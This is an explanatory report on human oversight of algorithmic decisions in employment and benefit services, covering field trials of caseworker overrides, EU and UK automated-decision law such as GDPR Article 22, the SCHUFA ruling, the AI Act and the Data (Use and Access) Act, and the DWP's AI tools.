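The explanations, which should have helped counsellors spot mistakes, made it harder for them to do so when jobseekers had a college education. The model associated college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to think it lowered the risk. Among the 5,728 cases that the model rated high-risk, showing an explanation reduced the accuracy of the final rating by about 14 percentage points when it listed college education and by about 3.5 points when it did not. Wan and colleagues think that counsellors focused on the characteristic they disagreed with and paid less attention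 to everything else.

Changing a rating was risky even when counsellors saw only the score, without an explanation. In high-risk cases where college education would not have been on the list, the ratings these counsellors changed were 43 percentage points less likely to be right than the ones they kept, after allowing for the score and the time of year. Even if every rating they kept was right, at most about 57 per cent of the changed ratings could have been right.

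The counsellors' mistakes reflected shared beliefs about certain kinds of people. They tended to lower the risk rating for graduates and, much more weakly, to raise it for people from outside the European Economic Area. The second tendency could be prejudice or a fair reading of the job market, and the study did not test which.

There are reasons to be careful with these results:

- Only three centres received the explanations, so local differences could account for some of the effect.
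- The pandemic began in the middle of the trial. Some jobseekers whom a counsellor had sensibly judged employable could then have struggled to find work, which would make the counsellor look wrong.
- Every counsellor saw a score, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without one.

*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier field intervention in which explanations made staff slightly more confident and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. The two studies' teams overlapped, and their results are compatible because decisions can get worse where counsellors and the model disagree about what matters, even if the average across all cases barely changes.

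The counsellors never found out whether their ratings had been right. Swiss caseworkers had a similar problem, because they often lost track of people who left the employment office. It is hard to learn when to trust your own judgement over a computer's if you never see which was right, so regular feedback on past cases would be a sensible remedy for staff who reject good advice.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

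In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made entirely by computer, some stress that staff must keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of these policies depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence suggests people generally can't.

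If Green is right, requiring human review can itself cause harm. A government can adopt a flawed tool that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon, because a person is supposedly checking the results. When the tool goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker who approved the result. In Austria, the court relied on advisers' oversight before anyone had seen it work in compulsory everyday use.

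People sometimes catch a computer's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with what the caller had said and with other records. A benefits caseworker who sees only a score and a few boxes from an online form would be much less likely to notice a problem.

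The hotline study is good evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. Green's other point still holds, because a rushed benefits caseworker may not be able to spot bad scores even though trained hotline staff can. An agency would need evidence about its own staff and tool.

### What might make oversight work better

Training is the most common suggestion. The Swiss caseworkers had a one-hour introduction to the website, and the Portuguese-speaking counsellors attended an information session. Neither trial compared trained staff with untrained staff, so the poor results don't show that better training would fail. Wan and colleagues recommend explaining how the model was built, including why it might associate college education with a higher risk, and showing counsellors both the model's mistakes and their own. This training is much more demanding than teaching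 staff to operate the tool, and it won't help a caseworker who has four minutes per claim.

The Swiss system also showed its uncertainty by marking several programmes as good options when the data could not separate them. Behncke and colleagues randomly varied the level of statistical confidence used to sort the programmes, but this did not seem to affect caseworkers' behaviour. The test was weak, however, because caseworkers never opened most of the predictions. Displaying uncertainty might have more effect on staff who already look at the score and tend to accept it.

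Caseworkers could also record their own view before seeing the automated advice. They could then compare the two, and the agency would have a record of every disagreement. Neither the Swiss nor the Portuguese-language trial tested this. It should reduce automation bias, but it might not help a counsellor with a mistaken belief about graduates, since she would record that belief first and might then feel bound to defend it. It also adds work to every case, including those where the caseworker's view matches the advice.

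Making reviewers answerable for their decisions may also help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. An agency would have to hold caseworkers accountable for accepting a result as well as for changing it, whereas advisers in Austria had to justify only their changes.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to produce evidence, for the public to review, that the tool is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. The Swiss trial shows why this is worth doing. It took about seven months, and Switzerland learned before any national launch that caseworkers with full discretion would probably ignore the system.

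An agency could run a cheaper test on closed cases, where no claimant's payment would be at risk. It would put wrong scores into some files, give caseworkers their normal time limit and count how many of the errors they caught. Another group of caseworkers would decide the same cases without scores. Comparing the two groups would show whether the tool improves decisions.

Agencies that use generative AI need tests of this kind because the older trials covered only scores, ratings and short lists of reasons. A draft decision like Nevada's contains a whole argument, which a referee may find harder to disregard than a number.

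### If the model predicts better, should it choose?

Models are better than caseworkers at predicting who will be out of work for a long time. Kern and colleagues call them much more accurate than people, citing work by the Swedish employment service and by Arni and Schiprowski in Switzerland. This fits more than 60 years of psychological research in which statistical formulas and simple rules have been more accurate than human judgement at predicting outcomes such as academic success and job performance.

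*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024) mentions a pilot in the Swiss canton of Fribourg that gave employment caseworkers an estimate of how long each person would be unemployed. In a preprint of *From rules to forests*, Junquera and Kern (2024) report that a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, outperformed the rules that Catalonia uses to profile jobseekers.

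The predictions are far from certain. One common measure of a model is how often it gives a higher risk to a random person who became long-term unemployed than to a random person who did not. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Kern and colleagues cite results of 63 to 83 per cent for models in various countries. They note that different statistical methods perform about equally well, which suggests that the main limit is what employment records can reveal about a person's future.

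If an agency only wants to predict who will be out of work in a year, it should probably start with the model. A caseworker may still improve on the model's prediction, as Ernst and colleagues suggest for Flanders, because even a caseworker who predicts less accurately on average may know the decisive fact in a particular case.

Choosing who gets which help takes more than predicting who is at risk of unemployment because, as the Austrian system showed, a person's risk does not show whether a course would reduce it. Even with an accurate estimate of the benefit, someone would still have to decide which outcome to aim for. The Swiss caseworkers who wanted lasting work for their clients disagreed with their system's focus on the next 12 months, and more data would not have settled that disagreement.

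Accuracy can also conflict with fairness. Kern and colleagues describe research on the Flemish model that found discrimination against minority groups increased as the model got better at identifying people who would become long-term unemployed. Raising the threshold for labelling someone high-risk reduced the discrimination, but would presumably also miss more people who needed help. Someone answerable to the public should decide how much discrimination to accept in order to reach more of those people.

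Improving predictions may be the wrong priority for an agency. In a simplified model from *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), when a programme can serve only a small share of the population, adding a few places does far more good than making the predictions slightly better. If there are 50 training places for 1,000 people who need one, a better ranking changes which 50 get in but still leaves 950 without a place.

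The claimant's own judgement matters as well. In the Swiss trial, only caseworkers could see the predictions and choose the programme. A jobseeker who refused it could have her benefit suspended. The predictions might have been more useful to the jobseekers. If Dana learned that people like her worked 6.1 months in the year after a computer course, she could weigh that against her hope of becoming a bookkeeper and the afternoons she spends with her father.

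### What 100 corrections can hide

Suppose software sorts 10,000 jobseekers into groups and puts 1,500 of them in the wrong one. Staff then change 100 results. Even if every change is right, they have corrected only one error in 15, and 1,400 remain.

Staff can also change a result that was right. The number of errors after their review is:

errors left = original errors − mistakes corrected + correct results spoiled

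The table assumes that whenever staff change a wrong result, they choose the right group.

| Results changed | Mistakes corrected | Correct results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all rightly | 100 | 0 | 1,400 |
| 100, half of them rightly | 50 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 100, picked at random | 15 | 85 | 1,570 |
| 2,000, picked at random | 300 | 1,700 | 2,900 |

The override rate is 1 per cent in the first three rows, although staff helped in one, made no difference in one and did harm in one. In the last row, the rate is 20 per cent and the number of errors has nearly doubled. A 1 per cent rate could also mean perfect oversight, if the software had made only 100 mistakes and staff had found them all.

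The AMS's tracking of advisers' corrections counted in its favour in court, but an adviser could avoid attention by changing a few results at random. The tracking would not show that these changes had made the results worse.

To find out whether oversight works, an agency has to check the results that staff left alone as well as those they changed. In this example, it could draw 400 of the 9,900 unchanged results at random and have experienced staff talk to each claimant and choose a group without seeing the original one. If 1,400 of the unchanged results were wrong, the staff should find about 57 errors in the sample. They could review all 100 changed results in the same way, and look separately at results for claimants such as older or foreign-born jobseekers.

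This works best where the right answer depends on facts that staff can check now, such as whether someone has care duties. If the groups depend on a prediction, the agency must also wait to see who finds work, and help given in the meantime can change the outcome. A jobseeker rated high-risk might find a job because the rating got her onto a good course, and simply comparing ratings with outcomes would then count hers as a mistake.

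## European and UK law: when human involvement counts as meaningful

Under European and UK law, the strictest rules on automated decisions apply only when no person took enough part in a decision for it to count as human. An agency can avoid these rules by showing that its caseworkers really consider each case, so it has a reason to claim that they do. Sampling past decisions can show whether caseworkers catch a computer's mistakes, but the legal test mostly depends on whether they took enough part in the decision.

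Benefit agencies face three sets of rules. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions throughout the EU. The EU's AI Act adds human oversight duties for certain AI systems, but the main duties do not apply until December 2027. The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with a more permissive version.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) listed three conditions that must all hold for the right to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

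The last condition is easy to meet when software stops a benefit, because that changes what the state owes the claimant. It is harder to meet when Dana is refused a training course, since Dana may have had no legal entitlement to it. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, and losing the chance to retrain could matter at least as much to a 52-year-old warehouse worker.

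An automated decision can be unlawful even if it causes only a temporary loss of income. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million because its software blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the board of EU data protection regulators. Uber has appealed. Some of the blocks were temporary, but drivers could not earn through Uber while they lasted. A benefit suspension has a similar effect on a claimant.

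The word "solely" in Article 22 causes the most trouble, because on a literal reading one click by an official would take a decision outside the article. EU data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and a token gesture is not enough. The idea of "meaningful" involvement comes from these guidelines, as the word does not appear in Article 22. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, and the first Austrian court to rule on the AMS algorithm read "solely" literally.

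Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A benefit agency will normally need a law that authorises the automated decision, because it does not usually have a contract with the claimant, and consent means little if refusing it could cost someone their income. To use health or other sensitive data, the agency also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with safeguards.

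When the basis for an automated decision is a contract or consent, Article 22 requires that people can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It doesn't spell out these rights for decisions authorised by law, which could have left benefit claimants with less protection than bank customers. The CJEU held that the national law must provide the same three rights, so a law that lets software stop benefits must also give claimants a way to have a person intervene.

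### When the score is already the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but said the individual factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

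The CJEU rejected that argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court was worried that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

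The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, although its text describes a right. An agency that breaks it acts unlawfully even if no claimant complains. Many people in Michigan never appealed, and a prohibition helps people in that position, provided that a regulator notices the problem.

Not every score counts as a decision under SCHUFA. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the ruling relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the score. The result could be different if officials gave a score little weight, which is why Austria's highest administrative court wanted to know how AMS advisers would use their scores. Hamburg's data protection regulator saw a wider application on the day of the judgment, when it compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for someone else, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's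 credit scoring decision on AI*.

The judgment does not specify how strong the reliance must be, and a high rate of agreement between officers' decisions and the scores does not prove strong reliance. If officers refuse training to 97 of every 100 jobseekers with a low score, they might be copying the score, or the course might require a certificate that most of those jobseekers lack. Comparing their decisions with those of officers who had not seen the scores would help to show which explanation is correct.

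It is also unclear how well the court's reasoning fits an agency that produces its own scores. The case involved two organisations, and part of the problem was that neither could or would explain the result. An employment service that builds and uses its own model has all the information. The Austrian court applied SCHUFA to the AMS anyway. That seems right to me in substance, since a jobseeker is no better protected when the score and the refusal come from the same organisation.

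### An explanation that a claimant can use

People affected by an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even more puzzling.

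In the judgment, published by BAILII, the court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand which data it had used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough on its own. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

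Under this test, the AMS could not just give Dana its published equation. It could tell her that a woman aged 49 with the same record would have had a 46 per cent short-term chance of work, compared with Dana's 32 per cent. She can't change her age, but she would know how much it had counted against her. A list of the data would also let her spot a mistake, such as warehouse work recorded under the wrong kind of occupation.

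Trade secrets can still limit what a claimant sees. According to the court's own summary in CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. An EU benefit agency therefore could not refuse to give Dana the reasons just because its supplier considers them confidential.

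The judgment concerned automated decisions under Article 22. If a caseworker played a real part in refusing Dana a course, the agency could argue that it does not owe her this kind of explanation.

### What the AI Act expects of overseers

The EU's 2024 AI Act deals with that situation more directly. It regulates AI systems according to risk, and many of its duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision.

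Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also covers systems for recruiting and selecting workers, and systems that decide who gets into vocational training institutions. A model that scores jobseekers for an employment service could fall under the benefits and services category or the training category, depending on what the agency does with the score. A tool that only suggests vacancies is harder to classify.

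Developers can argue that a listed system is not high-risk if it only does a narrow or preparatory task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so an agency could not claim it for a system that predicts Dana's chances of finding work.

The Act covers less technology than Article 22. It applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Poland's questionnaire, Australia's penalty system and Michigan's MiDAS would therefore probably fall outside it. Simple statistical models like Austria's are a borderline case.

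Article 14 says that a developer must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or reverse its output;
- stop it.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The deployer must tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

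Like New York's repealed law, these articles mostly describe what an overseer must be able to do and leave open what she must do in a particular case. The duty to provide "support" might include enough time for the work, but the Act does not make this explicit. The Act's mention of automation bias is useful, though the experiments give little reason to think knowing about the bias is enough to prevent it.

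Article 86 entitles an affected person to a clear explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person believes that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions in which a caseworker was fully involved, but it does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

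### Which EU rules apply now

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than two weeks before that date the EU published a regulation postponing many of them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The delay covers the uses listed in Annex III, including employment and education (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

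The new date for standalone systems, such as software that scores jobseekers, is 2 December 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards and guidelines for compliance were not ready. Some claimants may wait even longer, because the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance, unless the design of those systems changed significantly.

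The date for Article 86 is less certain. The article is in a separate chapter on remedies, and under the original timetable it would have applied from August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems have been postponed. A claimant could ask for an explanation now, but an agency would have a plausible argument for refusing.

Article 22 has not changed. A second package of amendments, still going through the EU's legislative process, would revise the GDPR. As proposed in November 2025, it would reword Article 22 and loosen the exception for contracts, a change that matters more to lenders than to benefit agencies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that they then had to negotiate with the European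 Parliament. In mid-November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the changes as planned.

### The UK moves from prohibition to permission

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

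UK organisations can now generally make significant decisions by solely automated means, as long as they provide safeguards. Previously, they could do so only if an exception applied. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the new arrangement "a right of challenge with safeguards".

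There are four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision depended on profiling. UK law is now clearer on this point than Article 22, which leaves the test to guidelines and the courts, although failing the test has milder consequences in the UK.

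A stricter rule remains for health, ethnic origin and other sensitive data. According to ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, an organisation needs explicit consent, a contract, or a legal requirement or authorisation. If it relies on a contract or the law, it must also meet one of 23 conditions on substantial public interest. The rule applies even if the organisation uses only a little sensitive data or has inferred it. It could easily affect employment services. Austria's model included health impairments, and a system might infer an illness that nobody had entered from long gaps in someone's work record.

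The change may affect benefit agencies less than it appears to. The old rule already allowed them to automate decisions if legislation authorised it, and they still need a power in benefits law to stop someone's payment.

### What the UK regulator counts as meaningful

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator says that a person who is meaningfully involved should:

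- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data is not enough either. The New York act might have let a few trained supervisors oversee thousands of decisions, but the ICO's draft would treat most of those decisions as solely automated.

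The person also has to act before the decision takes effect. In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. In another, software uses profiling to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay, with no meaningful human involvement, so the new rules apply.

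The ICO has held for years that human involvement is not meaningful just because a reviewer has the formal power to disagree. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's earlier view that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also had to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. An office would have trouble giving its advisers that confidence if, as in Austria, it gets no credit for helping jobseekers whom they have moved up a group.

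The ICO uses "human intervention" to mean a human review carried out at the person's request after an automated decision. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that the reviewer should have all the relevant data, the original facts and anything the person adds. Organisations should also monitor the results, because the system may be faulty if reviewers often change its decisions. If they rarely do, that would be poor evidence that the system works, as Michigan's experience shows.

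The organisation must respond within a month, or three months if the request is complex. The draft does not say that the organisation must put the decision on hold in the meantime. A claimant whose payment has stopped could fall behind on her rent well before the ICO's deadline.

The draft's description of a decision could exclude many benefit systems. It says that a decision involves some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and that software applying a rule already set by a person may not be making a decision. Its example is a business that accepts only certain payment cards. But a system that cancels a benefit after a fixed number of missed appointments also applies a rule that people wrote in advance. If that doesn't count as a decision, the claimant would have none of the four safeguards.

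The ICO may not intend this. The same draft gives refusing a benefit and issuing a penalty as examples of decisions with legal effects, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* says a system does not need AI or complex algorithms to come under the rules. The final guidance should clarify the position, because fixed rules have done some of the worst damage in welfare.

As far as the public record shows, the ICO has not yet published a final version of its guidance on automated decision-making. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

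### Objections to the UK approach

The most basic objection is that the new law makes people protect themselves. Under the old rule, an organisation needed a justification before it automated a significant decision. Now a claimant has to realise that something is wrong and challenge it, and welfare claimants often don't. Some critics also dislike the power Article 22D gives ministers to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use it to tighten the test or to declare that a quick approval is enough.

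delli Santi (2025), in *The Data Use and Access Bill*, a briefing for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argued that the bill removed important protections and reduced transparency. He wanted Parliament to go the other way and extend the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions.

I think extending the safeguards to partly automated decisions is the best of the proposals. At present, an agency must offer them when its decisions are solely automated, but it can avoid this duty by adding a caseworker whose involvement barely counts as meaningful. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR has the same weakness, since adding a person can make a prohibited decision lawful. Extending the rights would lead to more requests for review, which would cost agencies money, but claimants would not have to prove how little the caseworker did before requesting one.

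The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) gives more practical reasons for its guidance: uncertainty about what the rules cover, and evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO expects the guidance to give organisations certainty and strengthen protection for individuals. A clear list of criteria should reduce the inconsistency, but it cannot restore the old prohibition, which Parliament chose to lift.

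### A refusal in under a minute

Suppose Dana applies for a long bookkeeping course. A machine-learning model gives her a low score for her chances of finding work, and the system proposes refusing her application. An officer approves the refusal in 50 seconds. The officer has the authority to change it, but her screen shows only the score.

| Rules | Main question | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
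| GDPR, Article 22 | Did someone with authority and the relevant information consider the case? | No, so the refusal is unlawful unless legislation authorises it and provides safeguards |
| UK law since February 2026 | Was there meaningful human involvement before the decision took effect? | No, so the agency must provide the four safeguards |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Could the officer understand the output and judge when to reject it, and did the agency support her? | Doubtful, because she had only a score |

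A bigger problem than the officer's speed is that she had nothing to weigh against the score. She could not have known that Dana had spent nineteen years with one employer or that Dana can't lift boxes for much longer. Her speed is not decisive, because no regime sets a minimum time, and a minute could be enough if the course required a certificate that Dana obviously lacked.

Under Article 22, the agency's best argument is probably that refusing Dana a course does not significantly affect her. That would be fairly convincing for a two-day workshop, but much less so for a course that could lead to a new occupation. The agency could also point to the officer's power to say no. In 2025 the Austrian court accepted advisers' involvement, but those advisers had to interview each jobseeker and had training on what the model left out, whereas Dana's officer neither interviewed her nor had her file.

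Under UK law, the answer also depends on how significant the refusal is. The ICO's draft lists employment opportunities and access to education as factors to consider, which helps Dana. But most of its criteria describe what a reviewer "should" do, and a court might interpret the Act less strictly. If the score used health data, the agency would also need one of the stricter legal grounds. Without one, it could have broken the law even if it later offered her a perfect review.

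The AI Act's training category might not cover an employment service's decision on whether to pay for a course, although its public services category might. If neither category covers the decision, the Act's duties on oversight and explanation don't apply.

Now suppose the officer has Dana's whole file, talks to her for ten minutes and still refuses. The decision is much fairer, but she would probably lose the right to human intervention under both Article 22 and UK law. She could still use any ordinary appeal available under benefits law. In the EU, Article 86 might also entitle her to an explanation once it clearly applies.

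Dana would not know which of these two things had happened, because the refusal letter could say in both cases that an officer had considered her application. To show otherwise, she would need a record of what the officer saw on screen and how long the case was open. The ICO's draft says that organisations should record how a person was involved. Such a record would help Dana if it showed that the officer saw only a single number and had the case open for 50 seconds, but not if it read only "reviewed by officer".

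## United Kingdom: AI in jobcentres and access to a person

In March 2026 the British government set out a guiding principle for its planned jobs, careers and skills service: "digital where possible, human when needed". Computers would handle routine work so that staff had more time to talk to people, according to the government blog post *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026). In late November a cyber-attack closed the online services of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). For six days, Universal Credit claimants who needed something had to phone or visit a jobcentre.

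### The journal, the coach and the phone line

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, whether or not they have a job. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) puts the number of claimants at 8.4 million. Most apply online and then manage their claim through an online account, which includes a journal where they exchange messages with DWP staff and report changes such as a new job.

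If Dana claimed Universal Credit, she would meet a work coach at her local jobcentre. They would draw up a Claimant Commitment, a list of her duties, such as spending a set number of hours a week looking for work. She would have to accept it to receive the benefit, and the DWP could sanction her if she missed a duty without a good reason.

It matters which member of staff she reaches, because her coach can change her job-search duties but a case manager usually deals with her payments. Someone on the helpline may have to pass her question on to one of them.

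Many claimants don't have to look for work, for example because of illness or caring duties. In October 2024, about 3 million claimants were in groups that the DWP could require to see a work coach, up from 2.6 million a year earlier. NEN's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants* reports these figures from the National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog. The DWP had added to the numbers by raising the earnings threshold below which people must search intensively for work.

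### Tools in use, on trial and on paper

*'An incredible resource ineffectively deployed'* (Markson, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the Work and Pensions Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, described two of the DWP's AI tools for everyday tasks. DWP ASK, then in development, was designed to help coaches find the right policy and guidance. Jobcentres were also testing Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI assistant, to help claimants with CVs and cover letters. By May 2025, 60 per cent of jobcentres were testing new AI approaches, though not necessarily Copilot.

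Dana would probably never see an answer from DWP ASK, so she could hardly decline it, but it could still affect her duties. The rules reduce what the DWP can ask of some carers. If the tool found the wrong page, her coach might require her to do a full-time job search despite the afternoons she spends with her father. That would be an ordinary human decision based on bad information. Dana could challenge the duties, but she might not know where the mistake came from.

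A claimant can at least read what Copilot writes, but she may find it hard to refuse. A coach can make preparing a CV one of her duties, and even if Copilot is optional, a claimant with ten minutes and no computer at home may feel she has to accept the draft. She would also need to check it, because if it turned "helped with stock records" into "managed inventory systems", an employer might hold the exaggeration against her.

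"Jobcentre in your pocket" is a much bigger plan, due in 2027–28. The committee complained that the DWP had not explained what the tool would be, how people would use it or which claimants it was meant to help. The March 2026 post is more specific. The government wants the service to offer help at any hour on a smartphone, match people to jobs that fit their schedules, and keep a record that follows them when they switch from the app to a person. With that record, Dana would not have to explain her father's condition again at every appointment.

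The same service will let the DWP see what claimants have done and how they are meeting the commitments agreed with their coach. Suppose the app suggests a warehouse job with afternoon shifts and Dana dismisses it. If the record shows only that she rejected a suitable vacancy, the DWP could use it as evidence against her. The government says it will use data it already holds to tailor support "always with transparency and consent". That promise doesn't clearly cover using app records to check whether claimants are meeting their commitments, and a claimant who withheld consent for those checks might put her payment at risk. The simplest protection would be a rule that rejecting a suggested job can count as a missed commitment only if a coach has first agreed the job with the claimant.

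A casework assistant proposed by a DWP official, meant to help staff make faster and more accurate benefit decisions, is even further from use. The proposal won a civil service competition in May 2026. The prize was £50,000 of technical support (Horton, 2026, *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*).

The DWP also uses machine learning to look for suspicious claims. In early 2025 its most senior official, Peter Schofield, told MPs that only one such system was in use, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. It covered Universal Credit advances, which are loans to claimants waiting for their first payment. The department was developing other systems to detect undeclared partners, self-employment and savings.

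| Tool | Latest known stage | Who uses the output | How it could affect a claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for checking advances | In use, early 2025 | Staff | Extra checks on a request for money |
| Model for choosing claims to review | Test, November 2026 | Staff | A review, which can lead to a changed payment |
| DWP ASK | In development, September 2025 | Work coaches | Duties based on wrong guidance |
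| Copilot for CVs | Trial, 2025 | Claimants and coaches | A poor CV, possibly prepared as a duty |
| "Jobcentre in your pocket" | Planned for 2027–28 | Claimants, and probably staff | A record of whether she met her duties |
| Casework assistant | Proposal, May 2026 | Benefits staff | A mistaken decision on her claim |

The first two tools look for incorrect payments, so the DWP is unlikely to let claimants opt out. It is unclear how a claimant would decline the use of the others, or whether her coach would record her refusal.

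In *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, the National Audit Office examined six examples, including trials of how jobcentres support claimants. It found indications of better customer service and productivity, but concluded that the department should apply good practice more consistently. In evidence to the MPs, the charity Mind had warned that AI amplifies discriminatory views of disabled people, and Women's Aid had warned that language tools may recognise only textbook English. Both warnings concerned AI in general, not the measured performance of the DWP's own tools. The committee asked the department to work with the employment support sector on a framework for using AI ethically.

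### Choosing whose claim to review

A Targeted Case Review checks whether someone is getting the right amount of Universal Credit. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, the DWP reviews claims it considers at risk of being incorrect, and may find that the claimant is getting too much or too little.

The DWP has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments at 8.5 per cent of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, or about £6.7 billion. Fraud accounted for 6.8 percentage points and honest mistakes for the rest. Some of the errors were the DWP's responsibility. The audit office objects that the DWP blames claimants for failing to declare other benefits properly, although its own records show which benefits they receive. Better use of those records would prevent some overpayments without requiring claimants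 to send in bank statements.

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved correct, and how the figures differed by protected characteristic, such as race or disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that the DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

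Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review. The DWP said staff would make all decisions. Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But a reviewer who finds something suspicious can pass the case on, so a model might start the process without referring anyone "directly".

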